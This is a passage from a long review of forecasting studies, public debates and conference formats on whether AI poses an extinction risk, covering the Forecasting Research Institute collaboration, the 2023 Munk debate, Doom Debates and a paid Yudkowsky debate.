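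This means some evidence would widen the disagreement. Riley began at 30 percent and would fall to 15 if the alignment researchers became less worried, or rise to nearly 34 if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both thought the alignment researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so Riley would most likely become more worried, moving further from Claire. By the study's measure, their disagreement would grow by about 10 percent.

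Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in both groups would learn nothing about the risk from whether the American economy grew by 4 percent a year, whether AI wrote successful apps and academic reviews, or whether the US government required testing before release. Whether the world economy would grow by 15 percent or more in some year before 2070 mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about a catastrophe by 2100, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some saw such growth as proof of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control AI.

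These scores are fragile. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the two deadly incidents, their median forecast of catastrophe, assuming the incidents happened, rose to 37 percent. After they spent an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17 percent, lower than their initial forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that concerned forecasters often expected particular policies to make little difference to their views, yet some became noticeably less worried during the project because policymakers had begun paying attention. People may not know what would change their minds until it happens, which is a problem for every method that relies on asking them for cruxes.

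### A wider disaster and a longer horizon

The sceptics, too, expected powerful AI by 2100, and they didn't think AI was harmless. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. They also extended the period to a thousand years.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
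|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| No such outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are again medians, so the columns need not add up to 100. The groups are close on this broader question, with the concerned group putting the chance of disaster at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. 80,000 Hours presented this as one of the study's most thought-provoking findings. The concerned group thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few decades, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics saying never.

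But much of the agreement comes from widening the question. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12 percent, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02 percent. The groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period this century, with medians of 32 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the sceptics, so their dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

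The sceptics offered several reasons for the long delay. AI that could do 95 percent of mental work might still need people for the rest, as self-driving cars have needed help with rare situations. Robots would probably improve more slowly than software. Companies or governments might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. The median sceptic put the chance of this at about 20 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 4 percent. Concerned participants answered that AI could act through people and computer networks, and that once it matched human researchers it would speed up its own development.

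### Two ways to multiply

Teshi, one of the concerned participants, gave a good explanation of why people reached such different estimates from the same arguments. Sceptics multiplied the chances of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the chances of the things that would have to go right for it to survive.

A forecaster's starting assumption about whether extinction or survival needs special explanation can matter more than any single estimate. If extinction requires ten steps, each with a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1 percent, the sceptics' initial median. If survival requires only two successes, each 90 percent likely, the chance of failure is 19 percent, close to the concerned group's final median. Both calculations are valid, and neither uses an extreme probability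 for any step. To resolve the dispute, the two groups would have to agree on which outcome needs special explanation, and no event before 2030 would settle that.

The sceptics and the concerned group both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group pointed to the large animals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments on any subject, so a better theoretical argument about AI was unlikely to persuade them.

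The lack of convergence is therefore evidence about the disagreement, though it doesn't show who is right. The sceptics spent 80 hours on the arguments without becoming more alarmed, although before 2023 it was reasonable to expect that superforecasters would. For most of these pairs, no single test of AI systems on the list would come close to settling the matter by 2030. Several surprising results together might do more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. There is also a limit on how much confident people can expect to change their forecasts. Someone who gives a probability of 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising it to 1 percent.

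Scholars in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of researchers who had taken part in these collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Some learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. These researchers could run studies together, while the AI participants mostly had to wait for real-world events to provide evidence.

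### The forecasts that have come due

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Three of the questions were about AI scores on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (the reading test from the debate experiments). Superforecasters had given the results that AI achieved probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent respectively, while experts had given them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. With the Olympiad gold medal included, the averages were 9.7 percent for superforecasters and 24.6 percent for experts.

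That favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give about 65 to one, but the results are far from independent, because all four mostly reflect language models improving faster than people expected.

Across all the questions in their own fields, experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. On climate technology they were less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, when the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were more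 accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. Their better AI forecasts may reflect a general tendency to expect a lot from technology more than superior knowledge of AI.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

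More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they were at $100 billion by July. Todd underestimated progress too, although he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He had predicted that AI models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

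### From AI progress to extinction

The tournament gives little support for the idea that people who were wrong about AI progress are also wrong about extinction. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so they give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more. This is a weak test, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and most participants were similarly accurate, which makes any link between skill and views hard to detect.

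How forecasters should revise a low estimate depends on why it was low. James, one of the sceptics, said that his view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because it would take time to build such an AI, for it to go wrong and for it to kill everyone. Somebody who reasons like this should become more worried when progress is several years ahead of schedule. The size of the effect can be roughly estimated from the sceptics' median forecasts, which gave the broader set of disasters a 7.6 percent chance before 2100 and 12 percent in the following century. If AI progressed so quickly that both centuries' danger fell into this one, the total would be about 20 percent. That is still below the concerned group's 35 percent, and most of the risk would be of disasters other than extinction.

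Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction mainly because killing every human is extremely difficult has less reason to change their mind. Fast progress also doesn't show that AI will want to harm people, or that companies and governments will fail to control it. Company leaders have predicted their systems' capabilities well, but that record doesn't cover whether those systems will be safe.

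More tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including the METR question. Another asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute has also started periodically asking a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members revisit a question from summer 2025 about how AI will affect society by 2040. Repeating questions lets researchers track changes of mind as they happen, instead of relying on people's memories or their guesses about what would persuade them. The panel's forecasts also show how much people differ within a single group. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that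 the typical forecast for one hard programming test was low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent by 2030.

### Mapping a dispute without the disputants

A closed workshop is quicker than an adversarial collaboration, which takes months and needs willing opponents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held one on the automation of AI research, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about. The participants reached no consensus, and CSET reported on the workshop in *When AI Builds AI*. The pseudonyms in the forecasting study balance privacy and openness better than a closed workshop does, because readers can follow Blake's and Yael's reasoning and numbers without knowing who they are.

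In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to extract arguments from existing interviews rather than holding a meeting. Their source was almost 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and business leaders. Two language models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined their work. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

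They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different guests, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of these pairs. For each contradictory pair, the models searched for the root disagreements, those that would remain if all the others were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
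|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests stated many facts but seldom disagreed about them. One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of P(doom) are at opposite ends of Field's range. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could contain a failure before it became irreversible. These two questions would be good topics for a moderated debate between them.

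Koçak and colleagues point out that Rosenberg's team, which spent months working with the people concerned, also found disagreements about forecasts and causes to be more important than moral ones. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging. But an algorithm working from transcripts has to fill many gaps. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated, and speakers left their values unstated more often than anything else. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196. This is reassuring about the extraction, but less informative about whether the models correctly identified the root of a dispute between two people who had never spoken to each other.

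The disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues found behind the forecasts, about how far to trust a long theoretical argument, also has no obvious place among the five types of premise. A guest who distrusts such arguments may not make one, which leaves nothing to extract, whereas an opponent in a live exchange can ask why. The transcripts also contain few probabilities and no commitments about what would change a guest's mind, so researchers can use them to identify a promising crux but not to show how much settling it would matter to either person.

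## Debates before a mass audience, 2023–2026

LeCun had already argued about extinction before a paying audience at the Munk Debates. The Toronto series is funded by a mining magnate's foundation, and its well-known speakers usually debate in a concert hall. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

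Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. The four then talked freely for about 40 minutes, with a moderator, before making closing statements. The writer Karl von Wendt summarised their positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*:

| | Is superhuman AI coming? | Is it an existential threat? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Yes | Yes, with a chance above 10% | Nobody should assume it will be safe or impossible |
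| Bengio | Yes, in 5 to 20 years | Yes | People have to take the risk seriously to prevent the worst |
| LeCun | Yes, though important parts are missing | No, designers will keep it docile | Too much caution stifles innovation |
| Mitchell | Not in the foreseeable future | No, the fear is science fiction | Talk of extinction distracts from present harms |

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side for nearly opposite reasons. LeCun thought people could build superhuman AI and would be sensible enough to build it safely, and that if criminals misused AI, others would have better AI to stop them. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

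Bengio later corrected von Wendt's post, which had listed 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability of catastrophe. The figure was for superhuman AI, and he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

### A shift of three points

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Von Wendt first saw a final result of 61–39 in favour, but the organisers later published 64–36, which they list as a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

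Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but this figure is the net shift. If the same people had voted both times, anywhere from 3 to 69 percent of them could have switched.

The people who voted before and after the debate probably weren't all the same, since the voting system had failed and the organisers collected the second votes by email. If nobody had changed their mind, but 40 percent of the motion's opponents and only 35 percent of its supporters had answered the email, the result would still have been 64–36. The true shift may also have been larger than 3 points. Von Wendt counted the raised hands of the people sitting behind the stage, visible in the video, and found almost a tie.

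In 2018, a technical error had already led Munk Debates to announce that the political strategist Steve Bannon had won over the audience, when opinion had not moved. A 3-point swing is also small for the series, whose median swing over 33 debates is 6 points.

So the vote gives no good evidence that either side argued better. It is reasonable to conclude that most voters agreed with the motion both times and that the debate didn't produce a large swing. One reader suggested that the initial 67 percent might reflect a general fear of new technology, and that people with no firm view move towards 50–50 after hearing two pairs of clever speakers disagree. That would explain a small loss for the more popular side even if LeCun and Mitchell's arguments persuaded no one.

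### What forum members made of it

Von Wendt, who admitted he was heavily biased, thought Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments but came across as no more convincing than their opponents. He suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look moderate. If so, he thought, Bengio might do better next to someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky. This tactic would work equally well for a side that was wrong.

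A reader who had watched the same debate thought that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and that Tegmark mostly attacked straw men. The reader still moved towards Bengio's view, because LeCun and Mitchell had said nothing the reader found new. The same reader concluded from von Wendt's post that LessWrong was an echo chamber. Von Wendt had written that he would have been among the 8 percent unwilling to change their minds, and another commenter was appalled to see this on a site about reasoning. Von Wendt explained that he had only meant he didn't expect to hear anything that would change his mind, because he knew the speakers' views.

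Several people noted that Bengio and Tegmark had missed a chance to answer Mitchell's claim that a superintelligent AI would be clever enough to know what people really wanted. They could have replied that knowing what people want is different from caring about it, a distinction also missing from Ernest Davis's review of *Superintelligence*. But a sceptic in the thread pointed out that this reply shows only that an intelligent AI with terrible goals is possible, and many things are possible that nobody needs to prepare for. Someone who starts out thinking the danger is remote needs a reason to think that developers are likely to build such an AI.

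Forum members also disagreed about how concrete to be on stage. One viewer complained that advocates tend to describe an exponential curve, panic and gloss over the details, when the public needs to hear step by step how a disaster would happen. The usual objection is that opponents will find flaws in any particular story. Another commenter asked what advocates could say instead, since "the AI will find a way because it's really smart" sounds unconvincing. As a compromise, a third suggested arguing that companies are trying to build something like a new intelligent species that can copy itself, that nobody has a good way to tell whether it means well, and that there may eventually be billions of these AIs, so extinction should at least be considered possible. The second commenter thought this was the most persuasive version but still wasn't convinced about extinction, because they doubted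 that anyone could get to billions of AIs without solving the safety problems on the way.

LeCun made one testable prediction, that language models would soon be obsolete. More than three years later, companies still build their leading AI systems around language models.

### Common ground that the motion hid

Some members blamed the format more than the speakers. One wrote that it set people against each other who agreed on a good deal, including that AI already causes harm and that the harm could grow. Another forum writer, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, listed ways the four debaters had talked past each other.

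LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to admit there was a threat so that they would solve it. One writer compared this to fire in a modern city. Fires rarely spread there, so a visitor might say they are not a serious threat, but the head of the fire department, who knows why they rarely spread, thinks about the threat all day. A reader noted that LeCun had compared dangerous AI to a car without brakes. If crashing the car would destroy civilisation, LeCun seems to accept the danger and to disagree only about how easy it is to fit the brakes.

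The motion also set no date, but all four speakers kept arguing about how soon superhuman AI would arrive and whether language models would lead to it. A threat can be existential even if it is far off, as a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be. The speakers also shifted from whether the threat was real to what governments should do about it. These are separate questions, since a person can consider alcoholism a terrible problem and still oppose Prohibition.

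The writer most strongly criticized Mitchell's claim that discussing extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. The writer argued that the debate should be about the size of the risk, because a chance of extinction above 10 percent within 50 years would deserve attention even if other causes received less, while a negligible chance could be dismissed without mentioning distraction. Another reader objected that public attention is limited and that it is legitimate to demand sane priorities. The writer partly agreed, adding that movements also compete for status, which is why people take the competition so personally.

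The complaint about hidden common ground is right about LeCun and much less so about Mitchell. LeCun had published a design for human-level AI. He thought people could keep such an AI subservient, while the forum writer thought it would be indifferent to human interests. That narrow technical dispute could have been the whole subject of a good debate. Another possible motion was that companies should publish powerful AI systems for anyone to use, which LeCun favoured. But Mitchell disagreed with the other three about what AI could become, and rewording the motion would not have changed that. A yes-or-no vote can't show whether the audience found LeCun or Mitchell persuasive.

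### Conjecture offers to debate anyone

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company whose staff mostly expect advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, made a standing offer to debate the subject in public. Anyone could email the company to propose a topic and a platform, though Conjecture preferred live discussions streamed on YouTube or Twitch. It said it would give priority to people with more reach or prominence and explain any refusals. Suggested topics included whether extinction is the default outcome, whether a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence is feasible, and whether developers should release powerful AI openly.

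The company's earlier debates were technical discussions between specialists. It now argued that the conversation should be much broader because AI would transform everyone's world. It claimed that public debates filter out weaker arguments and force speakers either to stay consistent with their recorded views or to visibly change their minds. As examples, it linked to a debate between its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and the software investor Joseph Jacks, and one between Robin Hanson and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on whether to pause AI research.

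A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong called the claim about filtering "extremely not true". They wrote that public debates very rarely converge on the truth, because many things that sound good on stage fail under careful analysis and speakers feel pressure to say whatever looks good. As alternatives, they suggested private discussions between experts with a public summary afterwards, adversarial collaborations with a public write-up, talks with audience questions, and panels of experts who disagree.

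Conjecture could fairly reply that its critic's methods don't bring people to agreement either. Soares and Christiano never agreed, and the forecasting institute's collaboration barely changed anyone's views. In a talk with questions, the lone speaker can leave out an awkward fact, as the single adviser could in the experiments with judges. A public summary of a private talk has the same weakness, because the people who write it choose what to include.

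The critic's best answer is that debate beat a single adviser on questions with a known answer, often with quotations that the judge could trust. Nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and a debate about it has no such quotations, so the audience is left with its impression of the speakers. Conjecture's order of priority makes this worse, because an opponent with a large following helps the company spread its message to more viewers but is not necessarily the person best placed to find a mistake in it.

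The two sides also wanted different things. Conjecture wanted to bring a question that affects everyone to people who had never considered it, and a careful report on an adversarial collaboration will reach few of them. The critic was asking how anyone finds out what is true. Conjecture claimed that debates do both. Debates can reach new people reasonably well, but that is no reason to expect them to help anyone find out what is true.

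### A host who takes a side

Liron Shapira, a software engineer and start-up founder who has read Yudkowsky for 20 years, started the online show Doom Debates in 2024. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he describes its mission as lowering P(doom) by giving the general public high-quality debate about extinction. He wants a society that expects everyone to have a thoughtful position on the risk, ideally one that puts it at 1 percent or higher.

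Shapira asks nearly every guest, "What's your P(doom)?" He then works through the reasons for the answer and tries to find where they disagree. In a May 2026 episode listed in *Doom Debates!*, the guest was an AI enthusiast who saw a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would supersede humanity and was fine with that outcome. They spent much of the hour on whether a very intelligent AI could have a pointless goal (the guest thought it wouldn't, because that would be boring) and whether it could secretly build tiny robots. They began naming their cruxes after 47 minutes and made closing statements eight minutes later.

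Shapira is right to ask for a number first, particularly when he also asks for a date. The science educator Justin Helps gave a P(doom) of 70 percent by 2100 but only 5 percent by 2040. Two people who agreed on the 2100 figure could still want quite different policies now. Asking for a number also lets the audience see how far apart host and guest are. In a two-hour debate that picked up where Hanson and Yudkowsky had left off in 2008, Shapira put the risk at about 50 percent and Hanson put it below 1 percent. Shapira thought they had brought out some of their cruxes, "though by no means all".

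A host who argues has advantages over a polite interviewer. Shapira complains that prominent people make weak claims about AI on friendly shows where nobody challenges them, and he knows the arguments well enough to notice when a guest changes the subject. His viewers also know where he stands. One admirer, who generally dislikes debates, said Shapira made the format work for Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball by holding them to the single question of how likely advanced AI is to go catastrophically wrong.

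But Shapira also chooses the topics, decides when a point is settled and publishes the recording. Guests get one attempt at answering arguments that he has practised on dozens of people. The show's mission also affects which outcomes count as progress. If Hanson persuaded a large audience that the risk was under 1 percent, a successful debate would be a failure by the show's own standard. In April 2026, after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the AI engineer John Alioto argued on the show that Yudkowsky's writing was violent rhetoric. Shapira both argued the opposite case and ran the discussion. He praised Alioto as respectful, so the dual role needn't spoil a conversation, but a neutral moderator would have been an easy improvement. At a conference in June, Shapira gave up some of this control by letting the audience vote on when his next challenger should take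 over.

The show gets more than 20,000 hours of viewing a month on YouTube and over 10,000 podcast downloads. Shapira takes no income from it and spends about $150,000 a year on production. Viewers have given more than $200,000, including $150,000 from one person. These figures show that some people value the show a great deal, but they don't measure whether it changes anyone's mind.

### Ten thousand dollars to debate Yudkowsky

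In spring 2026 an anonymous X user, whose username was a string of letters and digits beginning with 47f, offered $5,000 to anyone who would debate him. People came to describe him as the director of an AI lab, though his identity stayed secret. Shapira volunteered, but the challenger found a more famous opponent in Yudkowsky. The challenger put $10,000 in escrow with an independent company, to be held until Yudkowsky turned up.

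In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), a livestream three days before the recording, Shapira said that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky wanted people to have a way to show they were serious about debating him, and $10,000 was a good threshold. Shapira said the payment wasn't a cash grab, because Yudkowsky's time was worth far more and the movement had billionaires to turn to. Shapira agreed to host the debate on a personal channel whose name had nothing to do with doom.

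Before the debate, the challenger spent weeks calling Yudkowsky a coward and predicted that Shapira would refuse to publish the recording. Another user offered to bet $10,000 that Shapira would publish it. On the livestream, Shapira and his producer showed a screenshot of a donation from the challenger and asked an AI model to guess the challenger's identity from his phone network and writing style. They stopped after viewers objected. Shapira was joking for much of this, but an anonymous guest might reasonably have doubted the host's neutrality.

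They recorded the debate on 4 May. The challenger opened by saying that he forfeited, so the debate was over. He then spent about 50 minutes mostly accusing Yudkowsky of endangering AI researchers. He demanded that Yudkowsky disavow violence against them, which Yudkowsky did immediately and several more times. The challenger then said that Yudkowsky would still be to blame for any future attack. There was shouting and swearing, and Yudkowsky often interrupted.

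The challenger did touch on the risk itself, arguing that the future is unpredictable and so Yudkowsky had no right to be confident about it. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but anyone can confidently predict that a given ticket will lose. This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty rules out confidence, but it applies to AI only if human survival is like the winning ticket, one rare outcome among many bad ones. The sceptical forecasters denied this when they treated extinction as the outcome that needed special explanation, but the challenger didn't raise the point. The two came closest to something they could have settled when the challenger said that researchers know very well what goes on inside a language model. Yudkowsky responded by pointing to a question he had put to a prediction market, on whether anyone had extracted from a modern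 model the methods that make it smarter than older systems.

The payment failed as a test of seriousness. It showed that the challenger badly wanted to be on a recording with Yudkowsky, but a wealthy person can want that for many reasons. The contract, as Shapira described it, required Yudkowsky to appear but placed no requirements on the challenger. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Mathematical Olympiad involved no money and tested both men better, because each had to commit to a claim that could turn out wrong. Yudkowsky selected his opponent by money and Conjecture selected by fame, but neither criterion shows whether someone has an argument. Asking the challenger for a page of writing and agreeing on a motion beforehand would have cost him no money and might well have prevented the whole episode.

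### Did it damage the cause?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Yudkowsky should never have accepted, arguing that respected people choose carefully whom they appear with because taking part in a farce damages their reputation. The critic also objected to Yudkowsky's steampunk outfit, saying that someone with no degree and little charisma can't risk wearing a costume in front of strangers, who may judge all of AI safety by him. The critic asked him to keep writing but stop making public appearances, and quoted him as saying that if it ever began to look like a matter of life and death, he might change, or more likely withdraw from public view.

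Shapira defended Yudkowsky as having acted on principle by staying open to anyone who showed good faith. A refusal would also have let the challenger go on calling him a coward. The critic conceded that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison and might put the money to good use. Yudkowsky also rejected violence on camera, which had some value a few weeks after the attack on Altman's home, though he had done so many times before.

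Nobody measured how much damage the debate did. The critic cited an online poll in which 300 of 571 people said that others shouldn't take Yudkowsky seriously, but the poll came from one podcast's discussion forum and didn't measure the debate's effect. The argument about choosing opponents is still strong, but it supports turning down bad debates, which is a much smaller step than giving up public appearances.

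The people around the debate, however, had an incentive to repeat it, because a shouting match can benefit a channel even when it wastes everybody else's time. Shapira's notes for a discussion of the debate on 8 May include the headings "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment" and "Yud Wants Round 2". On a later livestream, Shapira and his producer joked about raising another $10,000 to bring Yudkowsky back, because "it's good content for us".

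### An AI checks the transcript

During the debate, the challenger kept telling the audience to "ask your clanker", slang for an AI, instead of making his own case. One forum member followed this suggestion, using software to transcribe the recording and then asking the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to check the facts and comment.

The model found mistakes on both sides. Yudkowsky had said that the transformers behind language models were just matrix multiplications, and the challenger rightly objected that they also do other things. The challenger had said that critics panned Yudkowsky's book. Several prominent reviews did, but the book was also a bestseller and won praise elsewhere. The model found no source for the challenger's claim that the writer Nassim Taleb considers Yudkowsky an idiot. Checks like these take very little time.

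The model also wrote that Yudkowsky had won easily, because his opponent had barely made an argument, and that the debate had produced "almost no signal" about the risk. Those judgements seem right, but readers have less reason to rely on them. The model speculated about the challenger's motives and assumed that he ran an AI lab. It wrote that he had spent a weekend being annoyed about the problem, when he had been taunting Yudkowsky for weeks. It also confirmed Yudkowsky's account of safety tests at Anthropic, the company that made the model. Organisers who use an AI this way would do better to ask only for checks that come with a source, and to repeat them with another company's model.

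## Conferences and forums rework the format, 2023–2026

Nathan Young runs debates at conferences and has tried several ways of improving them. In *Debate experiments*, written under the name nathanpmyoung, he blames bad debates mainly on status. Debaters have to think about how they look to the audience, which stops them from admitting they are wrong. A speaker who concedes a point loses face immediately, while the listeners get most of the benefit.

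This explains some of what went wrong in earlier debates, but not all of it. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in front of spectators, and the man who paid to debate Yudkowsky seemed to care about little except appearances. But the 22 forecasters in the adversarial collaboration had little public standing to protect, since they argued on a private forum and their answers appeared under pseudonyms, and they still hardly changed their minds. Protecting debaters' status may get them to concede small points sooner, but people who aren't persuaded will still disagree in private.

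### What each remedy should fix

tsvibt, whose post on better debates also suggested dropping the audience vote, proposes giving debaters a support team. Facilitators would ask each debater to restate the other's view, so that nobody wastes time rebutting a position the opponent doesn't hold. Ngo's shared summary had done this job in 2021.

Someone else would list the open points on a big screen and remind the debaters which one they were discussing. In 2008, Yudkowsky passed over Hanson's concession that his historical pattern might fail, which would have been hard to do with such a list in view. Helpers would also check simple claims and find the exact wording of sources during the debate, which would probably have caught the arithmetic mistake at Jane Street.

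Each debater could also bring a second, a colleague who knows the position well enough to look things up or step in with a point. A second might have found another way to explain the patterns of problem-solving that Yudkowsky couldn't put into words.

Finally, tsvibt wants several rounds on the same topic, with time in between to collect data and think about the other side's ideas. If a debater struggles with a thought on stage, the facilitator could ask the opponent to wait quietly. Most of the other remedies help people follow an argument, but these breaks and silences do more to address Young's complaint because they make it less embarrassing to change one's mind.

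A LessWrong proposal for public double crux would have two people work out together whether either of them should change their mind, rather than try to convince each other or an audience as debaters do. One facilitator would work with the pair and another with the audience, who would watch from elsewhere and write down what confused them in a shared document. The first facilitator would glance at the document and steer the conversation accordingly. This addresses a weakness of double crux in public, since an audience soon loses track when two people are searching for what their beliefs depend on.

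But the audience is still watching, so the pair have to think about their reputations. One commenter suggested that they record a private conversation, publish it if it succeeded, and otherwise announce only that it had failed. Readers could then work out the failure rate and see which people regularly succeeded. They wouldn't learn why the other conversations failed, though, and organisers have the most to learn from those failures.

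tsvibt suggests testing such methods on easy material first. Organisers would begin with concrete questions about which plenty of data exists, such as whether to take a certain food supplement, and move on to AI policy only when the support team was clearly helping. This is good advice, and Young's trials began at the difficult end.

### A king, two knights and a fool

The Curve is a yearly conference in Berkeley run by the Golden Gate Institute for AI. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a gathering of a few hundred AI researchers, company executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Young moderated two debates there, one between Daniel Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and the other between Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil. He intervened more than moderators usually do and gave each debater blocks of time in which to control the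 discussion, much as a commenter on tsvibt's post had proposed.

Both debates took a long time to reach the main disagreement. Young recalls Ball and Weil saying they hadn't really understood each other's positions when they arrived. They also weren't very interested in being moderated, so Ball spent far more of the time defending his view. Young thought Ball didn't mind, but the blocks of time were meant to prevent this.

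He then tried giving the status to somebody else. At LessOnline, a yearly conference in Berkeley for bloggers and their readers, he and a friend staged ten-minute debates at a pretend royal court. A king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it, and a fool asked questions. The knights seemed less attached to their positions than ordinary debaters would have been in such short exchanges. That is plausible, since they had only a game to lose. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of how a researcher would defend a view their career depends on.

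Young put one person in charge of the questions for a later session on the future of the Democratic Party. Oliver Habryka, who heads the company behind LessOnline, asked a panel whatever interested him, and Young kept others from taking up his time. When a panellist called on someone in the audience, Young asked Habryka whether he wanted the question answered. Habryka said no, and the panel moved on. When Habryka wanted to think, Young refused a question and the room sat in silence.

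| Event | What Young changed | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Kapoor, The Curve | Firm moderation, blocks of control | Solid but not spectacular |
| Ball and Weil, The Curve | The same | Okay, but one debater did most of the defending |
| Court debates, LessOnline | Role-play | Partly worked |
| The Democratic Party | One respected questioner | A genuine success |
| Steve Hsu and Noah Smith on China | A discussion after Hsu's talk | Okay, but nobody pinned Hsu down on facts |

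Young now thinks the most important part of the format is a knowledgeable questioner who won't let people dodge. His evidence is thin, and he was cautious in his own verdicts. He had no control group, and each trial had different speakers and a different topic, so Habryka's session may have gone well because of the panel or the subject. Young also organised the events and judged them himself. A better test would put the same pair through two formats on comparable questions, then ask each person to write down the other's position. Somebody who didn't know which format came first could mark the answers.

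Young also judges his events largely by how interesting they are. That is a reasonable standard for a conference, but an interesting discussion can leave everyone with the wrong answer. The experiments with a single adviser showed that a questioner does better with an opponent who knows what the speaker has left out. Young's China session had no such opponent, because Smith, by his own account, wasn't an expert.

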